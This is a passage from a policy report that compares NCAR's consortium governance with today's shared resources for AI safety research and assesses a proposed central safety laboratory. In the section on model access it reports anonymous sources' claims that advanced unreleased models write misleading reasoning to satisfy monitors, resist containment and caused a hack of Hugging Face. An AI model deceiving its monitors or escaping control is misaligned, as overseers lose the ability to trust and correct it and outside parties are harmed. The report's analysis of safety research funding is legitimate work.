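UCAR still manages NCAR, including the supercomputing center. The Climate Litigation Database listed no appeal against the injunction as of September 8, and there has been no sign since then of a final judgment or settlement. NSF has not announced a decision about the aircraft, the mesa laboratory or the scientific programs. The current agreement has about two years left. Even if UCAR wins in court, NSF could try to replace it when the agreement ends.

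Both UCAR and NCAR have temporary leaders. Eric Barron, a former director of NCAR, became UCAR's interim president in May, when Busalacchi stepped down early because of ill health. UCAR (2026) also mentioned the extraordinary demands of the job then. NCAR's director, Everette Joseph, left on November 13, although Meteorological Technology International had reported that his term had been extended until 2029. Gretchen Mullendore is the interim director. Nothing published so far establishes whether Joseph's departure was connected with the restructuring.

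### Which founding choices mattered?

Consortium management has probably helped NCAR the most. UCAR is a separate company with its own contracts, employees and lawyers, so it could sue its sponsor. If NCAR had been a government laboratory, its managers would have worked for the administration that wanted to break it up, and only outsiders such as the Environmental Defense Fund could have gone to court. Much of Jackson's reasoning depended on the duties that NSF had imposed on UCAR and the harm UCAR was suffering. Consortium management gives a consortium the means to resist but does not guarantee success. Associated Universities had the same kind of arrangement at Brookhaven and lost its contract in 1997.

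Federal ownership of the mesa made it easier for NSF to offer the laboratory to others. But NSF also tried to transfer the supercomputing center, which UCAR owns, because the agreements allow it. The wording of the agreements therefore seems to matter more than ownership. Ownership still helped UCAR a little in court, since Jackson counted the threat to its property among its financial injuries.

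Colorado's right to take back the mesa if anyone uses it for other purposes could discourage a buyer, but it would not stop NSF from moving the scientists elsewhere and leaving the building empty. None of the accounts of the lawsuits connects this clause with the dispute, and it is unclear whether the clause still applies as written in the 1960s.

It is also hard to tell how much UCAR's broad membership has helped. UCAR has almost ten times as many members as it did in 1959, when the Senate restored its $500,000, yet the Colorado senators' amendments failed. UCAR's lawyer told the court that the public comments overwhelmingly opposed restructuring NCAR, but no source shows how many came from member universities or whether the universities changed any votes in Congress.

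If UCAR is right about retaliation, choosing Boulder did more damage than any of these, though the trustees could not have foreseen in 1960 that a president would want to punish Colorado.

The policy of 1964 made NCAR vulnerable, but more federal sponsors would probably not have protected it. NCAR already had several, including NOAA, which was one of the agencies UCAR sued. The budget office oversees spending by all of them. NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, was no protection either. CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) reported that, according to one member, the administration had fired all 22 members of the board. Money from states, foundations or the universities themselves would have been more independent of the White House, but they probably could not have provided more than a small part of NCAR's budget.

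## Shared resources for AI safety research in 2026

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. It needs computing power, engineers, trained researchers and access to AI models, preferably including their weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have all of these. Most university scientists and small nonprofits do not, much as meteorology departments in 1958 had no research aircraft. They can apply for some of what they lack, but only through separate programs with different owners and rules.

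### Computing time

NSF, NCAR's sponsor, also leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. Government agencies and companies contribute computers, data and software, and researchers apply for them through one website. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental organizations as partners. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million in computing, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society.

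About 900 research teams and educators used NAIRR in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to run an operations center for NAIRR with a partner in Texas. The money will fund coordination, training and user support. Users will have a forum for their comments, but Bruch does not mention a role for them in governing the resource. NAIRR also lacks permanent legal status. MeriTalk reported that a group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally.

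Safety is only one of NAIRR's purposes. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) listed it among many eligible subjects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* described five projects. One tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and another helps scientists study the inner workings of language models. The other three dealt with crop pests, cervical cancer and untying knots. Five showcase projects are a poor sample, but safety researchers are clearly competing with people from many other fields.

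The British government has paid for the UK's AI Research Resource, which consists of two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, according to *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* estimates that by 2030 the government will have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn, an earlier Cambridge machine. The resource serves businesses as well as universities, and projects must take place in the UK.

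UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, says it offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour, so 10,000 of them equal less than two hours on the whole of Isambard-AI. A larger competition, which closed on July 17, 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, with 50,000 to 1.4 million for each applicant, according to *AI open access call*. The total is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if it ran continuously.

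The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has a much smaller system reserved for safety research. The center's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips, about a twentieth as many as Isambard-AI has and of an older type, and a team that helps users. Access is free, but according to the center, it was not accepting applications in April 2025 and reserved its limited capacity mainly for professors.

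### Access to models

A scientist who pays for a commercial AI service can send the model text and read its answers. This is enough to find out whether the model will help with a cyberattack, but not to see what happens inside it before it answers. For that, the scientist needs access to the model's weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest of these need more hardware than most laboratories own.

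The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) solves part of this problem by running open-weight models on shared computers:

1. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop, using NDIF's free software.
2. The software sends the experiment to a computer that has already loaded the model.
3. The researcher can read the model's internal values at any step, or change one and see how the answer changes.

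Many people can share a loaded model because an experiment may take only a fraction of a second. This lets NDIF manage with 32 graphics chips, the number given in its *Cracking open AI's black box*.

NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. A Northeastern team runs it with advice from an outside board of 11 people, mostly professors. Its computers are at the University of Illinois. Researchers need an American affiliation or an American collaborator to use them, but anyone can run the software on their own machines, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. By June 2026 scientists had published more than 110 papers using NDIF or its software, including some that didn't use the shared computers.

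That month NDIF featured Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1, which were well behind the frontier by then. Newer open-weight models are closer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. By this measure, outsiders can study the internals of fairly recent models, but they still cannot check whether their findings hold for a closed model that another company trained differently.

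The companies' own access programs do not fill this gap:

- OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which they can spend only on publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. Safety researchers still have to follow its usage policies, and can appeal if the company suspends them by mistake.
- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives free credits for safety research but no access to nonpublic or experimental models, according to Anthropic.

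By comparison, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that scientists in any field can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. In each case the company decides who gets access to its models.

### Government institutes

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has the strongest research staff of any public body described here. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike outside researchers, they have substantial computing resources and priority access to the best models, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

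Outsiders benefit from the AI Security Institute mainly through its grants. The largest program, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The first round drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects won a total of about £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some winners could also get computing credits.

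About a fifth of that money, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing division also contributed, along with foundations and the Canadian and Australian governments. The companies were therefore helping pay for research on the safety of their own products, although the institute ran the selection.

When the institute announced the winners, it said the next round would open in the summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. The Academy committee had complained about this kind of uncertainty in 1958. The institute's other programs have been smaller. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in any country, and an earlier program supported 20 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

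The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it new instructions to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, develop guidelines, and test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The instructions did not mention grants or computing time for outside researchers.

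### Training

The best-known training program is MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Many of the mentors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Applicants must be at least 18 but can come from any country and need no experience in AI safety. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS matches them. For its summer 2027 program, MATS is offering a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing. Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants for an extension were accepted.

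MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. It reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. As with NCAR's postdoctoral fellows, careful selection may explain much of this.

Two AI companies run their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, roughly ten times the yearly intake of NCAR's Advanced Study Program. Fellows work for four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers propose, with about $15,000 a month for computing. According to Anthropic, more than 65% have published their work, and more than 35% of past fellows joined the company. The program trains people for the field and also helps Anthropic recruit.

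OpenAI's first safety fellows started in September 2026 and will finish in February 2027. They get a stipend, mentors and computing support, and are expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026), so even people the company has picked and is paying must work largely from the outside.

### Comparison with NCAR

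None of these programs performs all four of NCAR's main functions:

| Resource | Common equipment | Permanent research staff | Training | Control by the research community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Yes | No, support staff only | Yes | No, but users can comment |
| UK AI Research Resource | Yes | No | Little | No, though two universities are partners |
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | Yes | No, support staff only | No | No |
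| NDIF | Yes | No, a small development team | Yes, workshops | Partly, through a university team and outside advisers |
| Companies' access programs | Public models only | No | No | No |
| AI Security Institute | Some computing for grant winners | Yes | Some support for grant winners | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Yes, mainly for testing | No | No |
| MATS | For its fellows | No | Yes | Partly, since mentors choose the fellows |
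| Companies' fellowships | For their fellows | No | Yes | No |

NDIF comes closest to UCAR's kind of university control, but one university runs it and the outside board only gives advice.

### Proposals for a central laboratory

Several groups have proposed putting far more of this work in one place, often calling the idea a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The proposals differ a good deal in what the laboratory would do.

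*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 paper by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, discussed the proposal most like NCAR, an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers and engineers plenty of computing power and access to advanced models. The paper also recognized that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that those companies might not want to share their models. Existing programs provide parts of such a project, but separately and mostly under national control.

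Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its member countries would run a single secure laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and would ban such work everywhere else. Companies have gone on developing frontier models in competition with one another.

European proposals have got further, though with a different purpose. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a detailed plan for a European laboratory that would build advanced AI and try to make it trustworthy. The European Commission had also cited CERN as a model for pooling AI research. In November 2025 it launched a €107 million pilot called RAISE, a virtual institute with no central laboratory. RAISE shares computing power, data and expertise, mainly to help scientists use AI in their own fields.

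In October 2026 the British government set aside £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and another £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wants the laboratory to become a major global institution. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the biosecurity program with up to £200 million in model credits, according to Collins (2026), in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The maximum is more than seven times the total value of the grants in the Alignment Project's first round.

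## Would a center like NCAR suit AI safety?

Lewis Ho and colleagues modeled their international AI Safety Project, the proposal closest to NCAR, on CERN and the international nuclear fusion project ITER. The comparison with NCAR below and the division of the argument into premises are this report's own, and Ho and colleagues might not accept either.

The center in question would study frontier models without building them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such a laboratory a "CERN for AI Safety", as opposed to a "CERN for Frontier AI" that would train the models itself. A center of this kind would be worth having if five things were true:

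1. Important safety research needs equipment or staff that no single group can afford.
2. The center could get hold of the models it has to study.
3. Enough independent university groups exist to own and use it.
4. Somebody would fund it steadily without steering its findings.
5. It could open in time to be useful.

NCAR's founders could take the second for granted and had little reason to worry about the fifth.

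### Equipment that one group cannot afford

Most university researchers have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers online. That year companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university.

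A shared center could not close this gap. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends $500 million in about five days, which is the size of New York's Empire AI, a large shared computing project for researchers. In 1959, by contrast, UCAR's planners could realistically expect to rent the best commercial computer available.

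But much safety research needs far less. Anyone can pay to test a commercial model, and NDIF's shared open-weight models need only 32 chips. A center's machines would matter for projects in between, such as retraining a large model many times to find out when a safety method fails. Meteorology in 1958 similarly did not depend on any single major facility.

The need for permanent staff is a better argument. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), in which physicists propose that theorists share computers and access to frontier models, argues that national laboratories with staff scientists can keep shared services running, while university groups keep losing the students and postdocs who run them. The physicists hope to benefit from such an arrangement, but the problem is real, and a safety group has it too when its only engineer graduates. The first premise is therefore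 true of some research, more because of the need for permanent staff than the need for computers.

### Who owns the models

Companies own the frontier models that an AI safety center would study, and they withhold the strongest ones. NCAR's scientists needed airplanes to reach clouds, but nobody owned what they studied. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then get only narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics.

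The sources were anonymous, and some probably wanted to influence that debate. Still, there is little doubt that stronger internal models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Safety researchers also have particular reason to study these models because, according to Mills's sources, the most advanced ones sometimes show none of their reasoning, or write a misleading account of it that satisfies the people monitoring them.

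A center could work on open-weight models instead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues pointed out that research on a model's inner workings may not require the latest model. Open models would therefore suit scientists developing general methods, but not anyone who wants to know whether a particular company's new model is safe. The usual estimates also compare open models with released ones, so open models must be further behind the best unreleased ones.

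Governments could require companies to give access. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. That will give researchers more information, but they will still need access to the models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that nobody in Britain has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let the AI Security Institute test a model before release. A proposed bill would have made testing mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026.

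A law might also help government testers without helping universities. To include outsiders, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit independent auditors, pay them with fees collected from companies, and decide which auditor examines which model. A university center could apply to be an auditor. But companies would choose whether to join the fee system, so those with the most to hide could stay out.

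The center could also place its own scientists inside the companies, where they could examine an unreleased model without moving its weights. NCAR did something similar, with less at stake, when it sent affiliate professors to universities. But the company would control the computers and could ask the visitors to leave, so the center would need a contract that guaranteed its scientists' right to publish and limited the company's reasons for ending the arrangement. A more powerful partner may demand that the center stay quiet, as NSF did in February 2026 when it ordered UCAR not to comment publicly on the restructuring.

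All these replies have some merit, but only required access and evaluators inside the companies would make it possible to examine the models that matter most, and a center could not secure either on its own. The second premise is currently false for unreleased models.

### The risk of wider access

Companies have good reasons to be careful besides commercial ones. Ho and colleagues wrote that participants in a shared project could leak a model by copying its weights, training an imitation on its answers, or learning enough about its design to reproduce it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warned that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading companies less reason to do safety research themselves. Its recommendations included careful limits on membership, strong information security, and part-time or advisory posts for the companies'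 researchers.

Such limits would conflict with NCAR's openness to outside users, visitors and students. A center that held frontier weights would have to vet its users, turn some away and check papers before publication.

The center would also have to contain the models. Mills's sources said that the companies' internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A new university-run center should not expect to contain them better than companies with far more money and experience.

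A reasonable compromise would be to let everyone use older and open-weight models at the center, while a small vetted staff studied the newest ones on the companies' premises. Most professors would then use the center as a service, while a few scientists did the most sensitive research. This would probably revive the 1960s argument over whether NCAR existed for its own staff or for the universities.

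### Universities to own it

AI safety has enough researchers for a center like NCAR, and it is a much larger field than atmospheric science was when UCAR began. More than 800 people applied to the first round of Britain's Alignment Project, and a new research center in New York plans to involve more than 80 scientists in that state alone.

Finding committed owners might be harder. UCAR's members had doctoral programs in the atmospheric sciences, so each had a group of professors whose careers depended on the field. AI safety more often interests a few people in a computer science department. If two of them leave for a company, the university may have no one who cares how the center is run.

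These researchers are also less independent than meteorologists were. AI companies give them computing credits, help pay for their grants and hire their students. UCAR's trustees had a similar relationship with NSF, but NSF was not a company selling products in their field. A center could bar people funded by AI companies from its board, although a strict rule might exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

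An AI safety center could draw staff away from universities, as critics feared NCAR would, and from AI companies. Ho and colleagues worried about the companies, where safety researchers can see how developers build the models and help make them safer. They suggested joint appointments, which would also suit professors. The third premise is therefore probably true, but ownership like UCAR's would need stronger rules against conflicts of interest.

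### A funder that leaves the findings alone

NCAR's experience since December 2025 is reason enough to doubt that a single federal agency would be a steady sponsor. A safety center could be in more danger than NCAR, because a finding that a popular model is unsafe might cost its developer billions of dollars or embarrass a government that had promoted it.

Government bodies in this field have already changed direction quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the mandate of Britain's institute shifted twice in 15 months, first narrowing from AI safety in general to national security. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken independent agencies and expose them to more partisan influence.

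Money from industry would bring a different problem. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). Researchers should accept it, but they should not depend on it, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose models they will be testing.

New York has tried mixing private and state funding. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, has $30 million from private donors, an initial $25 million from the state university system, and further state support, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). This mix protects the center from Washington better than NCAR's arrangement would, but protects it less from the influence of particular people. Tom Secunda, who led the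 donors, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which will supply the computing, according to SUNY's announcement of the gift. A future governor may also not share Kathy Hochul's view that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word".

An endowment would be safer than annual budgets. A center that spent 4% of a $1 billion endowment each year would have $40 million, enough for a substantial staff but not for much frontier computing. The fourth premise looks doubtful unless the center has an endowment or several unrelated sponsors.

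### Could it open in time?

NSF and UCAR signed their contract 2.4 years after the Academy committee's report, in June 1960, and NCAR's staff began moving into the finished laboratory more than eight and a half years after it. The formal dedication was on May 10, 1967, according to UCAR's *Original Dedication*.

AI changes a great deal in 2.4 years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests, in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. If it kept falling at that rate for as long as UCAR waited for its contract, the total would be:

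13^2.4 ≈ 470

An experiment that required $470,000 in model usage when the center was proposed would cost about $1,000 by the time the center got its contract. Prices do fall this much. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The result depends heavily on the score chosen. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the same wait would make the work about 40 times cheaper. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

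*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found a much smaller fall after adjusting the posted prices of thousands of models for quality. These prices were dropping by about half each year, or roughly sixfold in 2.4 years. The price of a completed task, however, had stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text as they reason and companies charge by the amount of text. A center's costs might therefore fall sharply if it repeated the same test every year, but it might save nothing if it always gave the newest models long, difficult tasks.

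A center should avoid equipment plans as detailed as the Blue Book's and instead rent machines or buy them in small batches. But a chip bought at the start would not fall 470-fold in value. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score fell six times as fast as the price of computing power, which suggests that better models and software caused most of the drop. Those models can often run on older chips. The center's total bill would not necessarily shrink either, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year.

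Salaries do not fall 13-fold a year, and good engineers remain useful when the models change. But if the center were delayed, they would miss several generations of models, and perhaps the decisions their research was supposed to inform. A training program need not wait for the center, because skill in designing experiments remains useful even though knowledge of one model's peculiarities soon goes out of date. UCAR's planners awarded their first graduate fellowships more than a year before the contract.

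A new center could also move faster than NCAR did. According to SUNY, Empire AI planned to begin research six months after it entered New York's budget, using computers and expert staff donated by the Simons Foundation. The Binghamton center was announced in January 2026 and launched ten months later, in November, with interim directors and much of its hiring still to do. The fifth premise is plausible for a center that starts with borrowed computers and no building, although negotiating access to unreleased models could easily take longer.

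### Comparing the alternatives

A center is only one way to spend the money. The ratings below are rough judgments from the evidence above:

| Option | Shared equipment and engineers | Unreleased models | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More grants | Few | No | Good with several funders | Fast |
| Bought computing time | Equipment only | No | Depends on the supplier | Fast |
| Government institute | Yes | Best prospects | Weak | Moderate |
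| Consortium without a building | Some | By agreement | Fair | Under a year to launch |
| Center like NCAR | Yes | By agreement | Fair | Slow if it has to build |

One advantage of grants over a single center is variety. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that several groups trying different approaches to safety might innovate faster than one large project. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns that concentrating talent, computing and decisions could harm both innovation and safety. Foresight instead offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. But it gives priority to people who want to work at a hub in person, so it also sees some value in bringing researchers together.

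Falling prices favor buying computing time over owning machines, but an award of time or credits does not always lead to research. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that give academics access to AI, six of them run by frontier companies. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about use or results. Lavinda had also won 25 accounts for a research team at an American university whose policy required a review of even free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request for approval, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. One short delay is weak evidence, but a center could get such approvals once for everyone who used its computers.

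A government institute has the best chance of seeing unreleased models, because it can offer security clearances and has the state's backing. Britain's institute already gets priority access. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the American center harder to abolish, but the administration could still influence what it tested and published, and university scientists would have no share in running it.

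New York's center comes closest to being a consortium without a building. Its scientists use Empire AI's machines but stay at their own institutions, so the universities don't lose them. This is closer to what the National Science Board approved in 1959 than to the laboratory UCAR built. John Calhoun objected that such consortia have no facility to rally around, but a shared computer may be enough for that. The center is too new to have shown whether this works, and sharing control would be harder among universities in many states.

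### The case for and against

Ho and colleagues make the best published case for a center. They argue that plentiful computing, engineers and access to models would let safety researchers work on a larger scale and coordinate better, and that the project's prestige might attract experts who now work on other things. The comparison with NCAR suggests that a consortium could also bargain with companies on behalf of all its members, and that one site for sensitive work would be easier to secure than fifty campuses.

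The best case against such a center builds on a doubt raised by Ho and colleagues. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether such a project would be the most effective approach, since it might struggle to get access to models and might divide experts between itself and the companies. If a center can study only public models, researchers with grants and rented computers could do most of the same work sooner, with less risk that one sponsor's change of mind would stop it all.

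The choice depends mainly on access to companies' unreleased models. If companies had to open them to independent scientists, a center with a permanent, vetted staff would be worth its cost, because few universities could meet the security requirements alone. Until then, a consortium with a small engineering staff and rented computers is the better investment. It could start by studying open-weight models, negotiate for access to others, and grow into a laboratory later if the companies or the law allowed it.
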